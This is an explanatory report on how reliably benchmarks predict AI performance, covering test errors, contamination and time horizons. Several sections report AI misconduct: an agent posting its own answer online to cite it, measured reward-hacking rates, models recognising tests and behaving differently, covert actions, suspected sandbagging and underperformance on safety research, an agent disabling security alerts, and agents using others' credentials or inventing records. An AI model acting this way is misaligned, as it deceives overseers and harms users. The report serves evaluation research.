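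Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent world in the second component of its data. Models score high on this component if they are good at long tasks with tools but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models. The five lowest were all from OpenAI. This pattern fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents and suggests that skill at coding doesn't automatically bring equal skill at mathematics. The component was only borderline significant, though, and Epoch AI doesn't claim that it settles the question.

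Epoch AI proposes testing models on an unusual task they haven't trained on, to see whether the scores still follow the general pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* comes close to this by giving ten models versions of three psychological tests. The models' overall results on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks, which favors the deep view. But scores on one part, completing visual patterns from multiple-choice options, had almost no correlation with that average (0.09). This is only weak evidence of an exception, because with ten models at most, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

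### Easy tasks that capable models fail

Researchers call a model's abilities "jagged" when it does well on some tasks and badly on others that seem no harder. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models could fail easy items while passing hard ones. Newer models do this too. On Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra repeatedly missed a few kinds of questions that most people can answer at a glance.

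In one of the psychological tests, which measures spatial memory, people and models struggled with different things. The player chooses boxes on a screen and has to keep track of earlier choices. People mainly struggled to remember their choices, and scored 0.98 out of 1 when they could see the history. The models always had the history, yet several scored near zero on the hard version with images. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description of the same scene. The text contained no new information, so GPT-5's difficulty was in using what was in the picture.

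For eight of the ten models, the pattern of easy and hard tests had little or no relation to the human pattern, or was the opposite of it. A person who has passed a difficult exam can usually be trusted with simpler work in the same field, but these results make it risky to assume the same of a model. The other two, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, matched people about as well as people match each other. Unevenness may therefore shrink as models improve, although two models are weak evidence.

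Consistency can also vary, both between runs of the same test and between tasks, and an index built from average scores can't show this. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easy image version of the memory test, with a standard deviation of 0.38 across three identical runs. GPT-5.5 ranked second of 15 for overall reliability on airline tasks but eighth on GAIA.

### Claude Opus 5.5 on two rankings

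A model's rank can change considerably between an index and a new set of tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in September 2026 with 58 points in its strongest setting, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 53 earlier that month. In November, Astra came first on ShellBench's everyday errands and Opus 5.5 came sixth of 12.

Opus was 0.4 points behind fifth place, so its exact rank means little. But it was 15.5 points behind Astra, and that gap is about three times the standard error it would have on a test of 100 tasks.

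Reasoning effort explains part of the difference. The Artificial Analysis result comes from Opus's strongest setting, while Koc and colleagues averaged three effort levels:

| ShellBench pass@1 | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.1% | 63.2% | 64.3% | 62.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38.3% | 49.7% | 52.9% | 47.0% |
| Gap | 21.8 points | 13.5 points | 11.4 points | 15.5 points |

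At high effort, Opus rises to fifth place and the gap shrinks by about a quarter. It might shrink further at maximum effort, which Koc and colleagues didn't test for Opus. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which gained even more from extra effort, had a similar reversal, ranking second on the September index at maximum effort but ninth on ShellBench.

The harness explains much less, since Opus scored between 45.1% and 49.3% in the five harnesses, and only 45.6% in Anthropic's own Claude Code. Opus's rank also depends on which models it is compared with, and ShellBench includes some, such as Claude Fable 5.2, that were probably too new for the September index. But the choice of models can't explain the gap between Opus and Astra.

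Strict grading could explain much of that gap. Because a ShellBench run has to meet every criterion, small differences in how often models meet each one become large differences in pass rate. In the earlier example of a task with eight criteria, a model that met each one 94% of the time passed 61% of runs. At 91% per criterion, it would pass only 47%. That three-point difference per criterion produces a gap nearly as large as the one between Astra and Opus. In one example from Koc and colleagues, Opus failed the dinner task because it left out two of the source files it had to name.

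The judge and the selection of tasks may also have affected the results. The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, is an OpenAI model and might give higher scores to answers written in a style like its own. A simple bias against Anthropic seems unlikely, because Fable 5.2 finished only 0.6 points behind Astra. The difficulty review used sample runs by Opus and Sol. If it removed tasks that were easy for Opus, it lowered Opus's score, but Sol went through the same review and still came third.

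What remains after these differences probably reflects Opus's own strengths and weaknesses. In July, the benchmarks on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard included tests of academic knowledge, scientific coding and finding facts in long documents, which differ from sorting through someone's outdated emails and receipts. The index can still be useful despite one reversal, since even a predictor that explains 77% of the variation will get some comparisons badly wrong. But a buyer who chose Opus for errands because it led the index would have got a model that failed more than half of them.

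### Predicting success from what a task demands

Another way to predict performance on new work is to rate the tasks themselves. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) sets out 18 scales for the knowledge and abilities a task demands, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, and finding relevant information. *Scales++* (2025), which builds on this work, has GPT-4o rate each task from 0 to 5 on 16 such scales, using a detailed guide for each scale.

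For example, a rater might give a physics problem a 5 for natural science and a 1 for finding relevant information, and give ShellBench's dinner task a 0 and a 4 for the same two demands. A statistical model can then learn from an AI system's past results how the system's chance of success changes as each demand rises. To estimate how the system would do on a new task, a company would rate the task and enter the ratings into the statistical model.

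This approach addresses two weaknesses of a composite index. It makes a separate prediction for each task, so a company can send the tasks that look safe to the AI system and the rest to a person. It also doesn't require anyone to have tried other models on a new task, because the ratings connect that task to older tasks.

Predicting a model's results on new questions from a familiar benchmark ("in-distribution") is easier than predicting its results on a new benchmark ("out-of-distribution"), because questions from a familiar benchmark tend to resemble those in the training data. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* reports high predictive power in both cases. Accurate out-of-distribution prediction matters more to a company with an unusual job, but it is harder to guarantee because some unfamiliar benchmarks can be much more unusual than others.

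The method assumes that the scales cover whatever makes a task hard for a model. The researchers chose scales that are meaningful to people, but in the psychological tests, what was hard for people was not what was hard for most of the models. Fitting the statistical model to each system's own results reduces this problem, because the fit can show that a demand barely affects that system. A difficulty that no scale describes is more serious. For example, if a model often fails to name its sources when instructed to, and no scale measures the difficulty of that instruction, the predictions will overestimate the model's success on every task that includes it. The ratings can also be wrong, especially when GPT-4o rates tasks that it can't do itself.

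### Whether a test measures what its name claims

Any prediction from a test score also depends on what the test measures. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe traits such as personality directly. Kearns applies it to AI, arguing that users care whether a model can do mathematics, and that a score on a mathematics benchmark is useful only as evidence of that.

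*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to check construct validity. A test should cover all the important parts of an ability (content validity). Its results should agree with those of other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and agree less closely with those of tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). Zhu reports that only 53.4% of the 445 benchmarks reviewed in the paper came with any evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% reported uncertainty or statistical tests when comparing models.

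A strong common factor across benchmarks makes it hard to show that any one of them measures a distinct ability (discriminant validity). Benchmark scores correlate at 0.79 within a subject and 0.68 between subjects, so a high score on a mathematics benchmark is only slightly better evidence of mathematical ability than of general ability.

Conversely, one benchmark can combine unrelated skills. The 19 tasks in Kearns's study all come from BIG-Bench Hard, which usually has a single overall score. Two of the tasks, both about recalling details from structured lists, correlate at 0.93. A task about sports and a logic puzzle about who is lying correlate at 0.11. The overall score doesn't show whether a model is good at one of these last two tasks and bad at the other.

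In ShellBench's dinner task, models choose a restaurant, but most failures occurred only because the model didn't name the required files. The pass rate therefore mainly measures how well models follow an instruction about sources.

Zhu used two tests to check whether the four benchmarks that imitate paid work measure something distinct. In the structural test, the four didn't form a factor of their own, so it gave no evidence of a separate ability. In the other test, three factors predicted their scores better than one average did, but the same was true of the other eight benchmarks. All twelve benchmarks together therefore seem to measure more than one kind of ability, without a clear division between paid work and exams. Both tests use only scores from the same leaderboard, so neither can show whether a high score on GDPval predicts good work in an actual job, which would require an independent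 measure of how well the models do that job.

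## Errors in the tests, and models that recognise or game them

Even a benchmark that tests the right ability can have mistakes in its answer key. Suppose 2% of the answers in the key are wrong. A perfect model would lose marks on those questions despite answering them correctly, and score 98%. Someone who sees only the score can't tell whether the model fails once in 50 tasks or never.

Wrong keys do much less harm when the aim is to rank models, because every model loses about the same share of its correct answers. If *e* is the share of wrong keys and *r* is a model's true success rate, then

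score = (1 − *e*) × *r*

This ignores the rare case in which a model's mistake happens to match a mistake in the key. With 2% wrong keys, the formula gives:

| True success rate | Score | True failure rate | Apparent failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58.8% | 40% | 41.2% |
| 90% | 88.2% | 10% | 11.8% |
| 98% | 96.0% | 2% | 4.0% |
| 99.9% | 97.9% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 100% | 98.0% | 0% | 2.0% |

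The models stay in the right order, and few people would care about the difference between 58.8% and 60%. But a model that fails on one task in 1,000 appears to fail on 21. The 98% model fails 20 times as often as the 99.9% model, yet on this test it appears to fail only about twice as often. Testers could correct the scores if they knew the share of wrong answer keys, but they would have to check the questions to find it.

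Repeating the test doesn't help, because a wrong answer key marks a correct answer as a failure every time. A perfect model would have only a 0.2% chance of getting through 300 different questions without a recorded failure, so it could almost never produce the failure-free series needed to show a failure rate under 1%.

Strict measures magnify the effect of wrong answer keys. If 2% of the keys in Humanity's First Exam were wrong and scattered at random, about 8% of its four-question families would contain one. A perfect model would fail those families and score about 92% on family pass^4. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4%. It also gave about 72 wrong answers, which is roughly what a dozen wrong keys would produce, because it answered each question six times. The scores alone can't rule out wrong keys as the main explanation, but they probably aren't, because Kelly and colleagues had people check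 the seed questions and traced most of the models' errors to misread pictures.

A grader can also accept bad work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the model a score of 99.99% on tests in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions. The grader must hardly ever reject good behavior, since each false alarm would count as a failure, but the score doesn't show how many real failures the grader missed. If it missed half of them, the true failure rate would be twice the reported one.

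### How many tasks have errors

In several well-known benchmarks, the share of faulty tasks is far above 2%. OpenAI examined the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench Verified and its harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, in June 2026. Nadgir and colleagues revised CORE-Bench Hard, a set of tasks on reproducing scientific results, before running their experiments.

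| Benchmark | Tasks covered | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| *τ-bench*, airline part | 50 | Errors in 24 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 that models often failed | Flaws in at least 59.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Public tasks | Faults in about 30%, by OpenAI's estimate |
| FrontierMath | All problems, before the correction | Errors in 42% |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 15 errors, and 20 tasks with shortcuts |

The SWE-bench Verified figure comes from 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which OpenAI chose because models often failed them. Faulty problems are most likely to be found in that group. The flaws OpenAI found affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, which is still a lot for a test of reliability. If no correct solution could pass those 82, a perfect programmer would score 84%, and all of that programmer's recorded failures would be due to errors in the test.

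As models improve, faulty tasks make up a growing share of their failures, and the faults become easier to find. Nadgir and colleagues found problems in CORE-Bench Hard that included wrong answers in the key, badly worded questions and grading mistakes. They argue that they could hardly have found these problems earlier, because weaker agents didn't get far enough to run into an unsolvable step or use a shortcut. So by the time someone can check a test thoroughly, the best models may already be close to its ceiling.

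Mistakes in running a test can also make its results wrong. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's results on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, 19 days after publishing them, because it had configured the test wrongly.

### Cleaned benchmarks

Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, propose "platinum" benchmarks, which people have checked carefully to remove wrong answer keys and ambiguous questions. They revised questions from 15 popular benchmarks and tested a wide range of models on them. The frontier models of the time still failed on simple tasks, including elementary-school math word problems, and consistently got some kinds of problem wrong.

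On the original benchmarks, a developer could have blamed such failures on bad questions. Newer models may have overcome these weaknesses, but the method still applies. It also takes little work when success rates are high, because a model that scores 98% on 1,000 questions leaves only 20 failures for a person to review.

Passes need checking too, because an agent can pass a faulty task without doing the job properly. Nadgir and colleagues used language models to search the agents' logs for undeserved failures and undeserved passes. For each recorded failure, they checked whether the agent had in fact done the job properly. For each recorded pass, they checked whether it had followed the right procedure and made the right calculation. People then read the logs of every failed task and every task that the models had flagged.

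Even this left errors behind. Nadgir and colleagues also built a second set of tasks in fields such as physics, engineering and economics. It had 24 tasks after a first round of checks. When they ran a different group of agents on it, they found further errors in a quarter of the tasks, removing five and regrading another. They treat both benchmarks as unfinished and expect to find more faults as new agents attempt them.

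### Questions seen in training

Wrong answer keys usually make a model look less reliable than it is. Contamination, where test questions end up in a model's training data, has the opposite effect, because the model may recall an answer it couldn't have worked out. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and concluded that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training.

Contamination distorts measures of repeated success more than it distorts averages. Suppose a model has memorized the answers to 30% of a benchmark's questions and has a 70% chance of answering each of the others correctly.

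| | Without contamination | With 30% memorized |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 70% | 79% |
| pass^5 | 17% | 42% |

Memorization raises the average by nine points but more than doubles the chance of five successes in a row, because a memorized answer tends to come out the same way every time. Repeating the benchmark to check for luck will therefore make the model look consistent, even though its chance of five successes in a row on a customer's new questions is still 17%.

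It helps to keep questions private, as Kelly and colleagues do with most of their exam. Another precaution is to test on material from a different source than the training data. OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests try to trick a model into giving dangerous help, and half of their prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data.

Developers can also fit a system to a benchmark without the model memorizing anything, by seeing which tasks fail and adjusting the instructions, time limits or tools until more of them pass. Nadgir and colleagues used tasks in other fields partly to check for this, and found little sign of a collapse in scores. GPT-5.4 at medium effort scored 94.9% on the main benchmark and 89.5% on the new fields. At its highest effort, it scored 97.4% and 100%. However, the new fields had only 19 tasks, so even the perfect score is compatible with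 a true success rate of 83%. The new tasks also had the same structure as the old ones.

### Scores earned without doing the task

Reward hacking is when a model exploits a loophole to earn a score without doing the task. Nadgir and colleagues looked for tasks in CORE-Bench Hard whose answer was in a document supplied with the code. An agent that copies the number gets full marks every time, but it hasn't shown that it can run the code, and a real user may not have a document containing the result.

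In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a case that is harder for a grader to catch. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes an unreleased agent that had to list lakes above a certain size and cite a web page. It found the right lakes but had no page to cite, so it posted its own answer online and cited that. Both the answer and the citation could pass a simple check.

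If a model turns a share *h* of its failures into recorded passes, then

apparent failure rate = (1 − *h*) × true failure rate

A model that fails on 10% of tasks and disguises half of those failures appears to fail on 5%. In real use, disguised failures are likely to do more damage than open ones because nobody knows to redo the work.

Reward hacking, unlike wrong answer keys, can also put models in the wrong order, because some models do it far more than others. The AI security company Gray Swan measured how often models did it in 25 scenarios for its Frontier Hazard Tracker. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, the rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

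These rates come from Gray Swan's scenarios, and ordinary benchmarks may offer fewer or different loopholes. There are also few scenarios. If a model either always or never cheats in a given scenario, a clean record in 25 would still be compatible with cheating in 11% of such situations. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is much too wide to be luck, but Astra's low figure is weaker evidence than it looks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself. But Gray Swan has also run security tests of Astra with OpenAI, so it isn't completely independent of the company.

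### How researchers detect evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Unlike a loophole, it can make reliability measurements misleading even when the model does the task well in the test, because the model may behave differently in real use.

Researchers mostly detect models recognising or gaming tests by reading their chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, OpenAI uses another model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to search this text for "metagaming". The system card defines this as reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored, instead of only about the task. If the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the result is supposed to mean, OpenAI calls it oversight gaming.

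This method misses any awareness that the model doesn't write down. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* (September 2025) reports that Anthropic therefore also examined the model's internal activity. Patterns linked to ideas such as "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger during training, and they became active when the model read emails designed to trick it into blackmail. Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that, even with such methods, models may recognize tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

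Sonnet 4.5 openly showed its awareness of being tested, by challenging the tester or refusing to answer, about 13% of the time. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that six newer models in one OpenAI safety test wrote that they were being evaluated in between 57.0% and 83.7% of attempts. These figures come from different tests and counting methods, so they don't measure a trend. Comparisons within one company are better evidence of a rise. Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra wrote about evaluation much more than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and the blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

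Models can show awareness of being tested in tests of ability as well as tests of behavior. Schoen of Apollo Research and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI reported in March 2026 that metagaming appeared in both, and that it increased while a model was being trained to become more capable.

Models also suspect a test when there isn't one. In real work comparable to the OpenAI safety test, the six models wrote about evaluation in 4.6% to 23.5% of cases. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* quotes much lower figures, with confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of internal Codex conversations and about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns. The higher rates come from cases the researchers selected because they resembled the test, while the lower ones come from general traffic and count only cases that a person confirmed. Any of these rates can therefore mislead if quoted without the kind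 of traffic it describes.

### What happens when the cues disappear

The clearest evidence that awareness of being tested changes models' behavior comes from experiments that add or remove it. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, trained two models to avoid covert actions such as lying or withholding information. The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models often speculated that they were being tested, and the training made them do so more explicitly. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed these remarks from the chain of thought and decreased when they added them, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. Apollo Research acknowledges that awareness could explain part of the improvement, so o3's rate in real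 use could be higher than 0.4%.

In a related experiment, Anthropic damped the internal patterns linked to suspicion in Sonnet 4.5. The model then mentioned tests much less and in some cases misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness accounted for only part of its improvement. Anthropic suspects a fairly innocent mechanism, in which recognizing a test reminds the model of its ethical principles. However, a pattern for "fake or suspicious content" may also help a model notice real fraud, so damping it could worsen behavior for reasons unrelated to tests.

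A clean test result is weaker evidence the more often the model recognizes that it is being tested. Apollo Research saw little misbehavior when it tested GPT-6 Astra before release, but concluded that the model was aware of being tested so often that this was not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a similar caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

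Models that recognise a test could also score lower on it. Anthropic's Risk Report discusses "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms, for instance on a test of dangerous abilities. thezvi suspects this in GPT-6.2 Astra, because OpenAI's biology tests showed little progress over GPT-6 Astra while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. This is a guess, since tests often disagree without any model holding back, as they did in ranking Claude Opus 5.5.

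The stated purpose of a task can affect a model's performance even when the model isn't thinking about tests. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI gave the model matching coding tasks described as either capabilities research or safety research. The model met about 16% of the hidden criteria under the first description and about 10% under the second. Telling it to be careful widened the gap by half. An OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic, and suggested that the model may find such tasks dubious without wanting to refuse them openly. In related work sessions, the chain of thought usually contained no obvious decision to do less. A search for metagaming could easily miss a difference like this, which OpenAI found by comparing results under the two descriptions.

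### OpenAI's comparison of a test with real use

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, describes a test called Respect Warnings in which all six models studied respected warnings less often than they did in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. The figures come from a November study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which compared the models' test results with their behavior in similar situations from anonymized Codex records. This difference is the opposite of the usual fear, which is that models behave better when they know they are in a test.

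A possible explanation is that the models misjudged what the test was for. They succeeded 46.1% of the time overall, 61.3% when they recognised that the test was about respecting warnings, and 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their materials. A model that expects planted instructions has a reason to distrust a genuine warning. But an unclear warning could cause both the wrong guess and the failure, so the difference doesn't by itself prove that wrong guesses caused the failures.

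Awareness alone would also have to be very powerful to explain the largest gap. Suppose success depended only on whether a model wrote about being in a test. The gap between test and real use would then be

(awareness in the test − awareness in real use) × effect of awareness on success

Given the reported ranges, awareness can differ by at most 79.1 points (83.7 − 4.6). For awareness alone to produce a gap of 37.4 points, it would have to cut a model's success rate by at least 47 points, which is more than the 38.5-point difference between right and wrong guesses. Some of the gap may therefore come from differences between the test cases and the real ones, and Hsu and Arnesen acknowledge that their matching is approximate.

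Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use. Six models provide limited evidence, but the pattern resembles the effect of wrong answer keys, which distort the failure rates without changing the order of the models. A company could reasonably use Respect Warnings to choose between two models, but the test's failure rates would badly overestimate how often either one ignores warnings in practice.

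The metagaming study gives other reasons not to assume that awareness spoils every result. A passage quoted in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* describes metagaming as broadly useful and not harmful in itself. Successful reward hacking also stayed very rare in the training environments the researchers examined, although the models were thinking more about how they would be graded.

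### Fixed tests, real use and adversarial auditing

OpenAI's December article recommends combining fixed tests with two other kinds of evidence. Fixed tests allow clean comparisons between models, but newer models may recognise a scenario as artificial when older ones did not. Testers can make scenarios more realistic by starting from real conversations. OpenAI has different models continue the same anonymized conversation, and for coding work it uses another model to imitate the responses of the software tools. A model may still recognise the test if an imitated response contains an inconsistency.

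Observing models at work avoids most of this artificiality. OpenAI's monitors have caught failures that no test had covered. For example, a user told one agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent turned off security alerts because it interpreted the instruction as covering them too. But observed failure rates are hard to compare between models because users and tasks change. The rates also include only the failures that the monitors detect. Safeguards that block an action prevent researchers from seeing what the model would have done next. Much of OpenAI's evidence comes from its own researchers, whose work is unlike that of most customers.

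To find rare failures, OpenAI uses auditor agents, which are models that search for ways to make another model misbehave. They change the task, watch the response and adapt the next attempt. These audits have found models that used other people's credentials to finish a job and models that invented replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI turns confirmed findings into new fixed tests. An audit can prove that a failure is possible, but it can't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use, because the auditor keeps changing the conditions until something goes wrong.

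## What can be known about a newly released model

People start using a new model on the day it comes out, long before anyone has finished auditing it. For the first few weeks they have the developer's results, a few quick outside tests and the impressions of early users. Studies that repeat the same tasks many times are usually published later, when a newer model may already have replaced the one tested.

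### The developer's own figures

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the company said Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, at about 5% of the cost per task. The score includes partial credit for incomplete work.

OpenAI compared Astra at the "xhigh" effort setting with Fable at its maximum setting. Extra effort usually raises a score, so this probably didn't give Astra an advantage in scores, but it made Fable look very expensive. thezvi reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable leads the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at maximum effort and ties with the other top models at 62 points at xhigh. A customer who ran Fable at xhigh might therefore lose little performance and pay much less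 than OpenAI's comparison implies.

The two averages also cover different tasks. Astra's includes all 122, while Fable's includes 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model had replaced Fable. Suppose Fable averaged 50% on the 113 tasks. Scoring zero on the other nine would lower its average to 46.3%, and full marks would raise it to 53.7%. Either would be a change of 3.7 points, which is large compared with the 5.5-point lead.

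Chance could also account for much of the lead. If the difference between the two models' scores had a standard deviation of 40 points across tasks, a comparison on about 120 tasks would have a standard error of 3.6 points.

OpenAI did report one result from repeated runs. AA-AnalystAgent tests whether a model can take the right figures from real spreadsheets and reports, and Astra answered 62.5% of its questions correctly on all five attempts. This score, called pass^5, is compatible with a wide range of average accuracies (pass@1). Astra's pass@1 is also 62.5% if it always passes or always fails each question, but 91% (the fifth root of 0.625) if every question is equally hard for it. A buyer needs both pass^5 and pass@1 to know whether to retry a failed question or give it to a person.

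### Quick tests from outside

About a week after GPT-6 Astra came out in September, outside researchers had tested how well it works without a chain of thought. Astra solved nearly every task they gave it, so *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives only a rough range for the length of task it completes half the time, from 8 minutes to an hour of human work. The researchers had earlier forecast that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. Even the bottom of the range is above that, so the quick test was good evidence that the improvement was large, but it didn't establish how large.

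Early users notice things that benchmark tables leave out. thezvi found that most feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra in its first ten days or so was negative. Users praised its ability to solve very hard problems but complained that it often misunderstood what they wanted. A benchmark with precise instructions could easily miss this weakness. User comments can't show how often the model fails, though, because people are more likely to post about a strange mistake than about an ordinary success.

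When a new model's time horizon has not been measured, some commentators calculate an estimate. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes a rule of thumb in which each five-point increase on the Epoch Capabilities Index doubles a model's time horizon at 80% success. The rule can be applied as soon as a model has an index value. If that value is two points too high, the estimated horizon will be about a third too long, before counting any error in the rule itself. The rule also depends on the relationship between index value and time horizon being the same for the new model as for older ones, which is one of the things a buyer would want to check.

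### Why repeated-run results come late

Between February 2024 and June 2026, the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index lasted a median of about seven weeks. That pace is hard for reliability studies to match. The newest models in the 2026 version of the Princeton study include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and by the end of November OpenAI had since released GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra.

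In August 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without a time horizon measurement. METR says it has limited capacity and advises against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable models.

METR's evaluation of a model typically takes at least one to two weeks, although the runs should take only about a day. Staff first set up access to the model, see how it behaves on a small set of practice tasks, choose a harness and fix failures caused by the set-up. They then launch six runs of each task, roughly 1,000 in all, and often have to restart some because the software or a task has broken. Afterwards they check whether the model had enough computation to finish, and several people review any run in which it may have cheated.

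METR published a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 in the same month the model was released. But its next large update, which covered GPT-6 Astra, appeared on 20 November 2026, 11 weeks after OpenAI began rolling out the model and three days after GPT-6.2 Astra launched.

Short tasks are much easier to repeat quickly than long ones. Kelly and colleagues had results from repeated runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Humanity's First Exam within a month of the model's release, because short answers need little setup or review. The earliest evidence therefore tends to concern easy questions, while people are buying the model for long jobs.

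### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon to express what a model can do in terms of human work. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a few very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score them.

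METR then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a task takes a person, *h* is the 50% time horizon (the value of *t* at which the formula gives a 50% chance of success), and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's original set of tasks, *h* was 4 hours 49 minutes, and the predicted success rate was 80% at 27 minutes. Those two points imply that *b* is about 0.58, so each doubling of a task's length divides the odds of success by 1.5.

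The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, measured by how long they take people, not how long the model works. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so a two-hour task is closer to what a freelance contractor could do in two hours than to what an experienced employee could.

On METR's original tasks, GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning it was estimated to succeed half the time on tasks that take people that long. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR currently runs each task six times, which is too few to establish that a model is dependable on any one task.

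### The missing 99% horizon

METR reports time horizons at 50% and 80% success, but unattended work needs a success rate of 99% or much higher. METR says it doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and these would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and to time people on. A few broken tasks could also ruin the result.

Anyone can extend the logistic curve to 99%, but another reasonable curve gives a very different answer. The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a half-life model, in which an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by *h*:

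chance of success = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

The table applies both models to Claude Opus 4.5. The half-life model has only one adjustable number, so it can match METR's 50% point or its 80% point but not both.

| Success rate | Logistic curve | Half-life model matched at 50% | Half-life model matched at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 24 min |
| 80% | 27 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min |
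| 90% | 7 min | 44 min | 13 min |
| 99% | 7 seconds | 4 min | 73 seconds |
| 99.9% | 0.1 seconds | 25 seconds | 7 seconds |

At 99%, the estimates differ by a factor of nearly 40. The logistic curve can't be right at the bottom of the table, since no meaningful software task takes a person a tenth of a second. The half-life model matched at 50% is also wrong at 80%, where it puts the horizon at more than three times the value METR measured.

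One possible reason is that tasks of the same length differ in how likely the model is to fail at them. If a model is likely to fail in the first few minutes of some tasks and hardly ever fails on others, its average success rate will drop quickly as tasks get longer and then level off. The half-life model could then fit each task without fitting the average. Deciding between the curves would take many short tasks and many runs of each.

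The 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, so METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate. That seems reasonable, but a growth rate doesn't help much without a starting point. If horizons double every four months, a model that starts at 4 minutes will reach an hour in about 15 months, and a model that starts at 7 seconds will take three years.

### Whether human time measures difficulty

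METR fits its curve on the assumption that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes it harder for a model by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops this assumption and reanalyses the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. It finds that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Fithian's estimates also predicted held-out results better than METR's method did.

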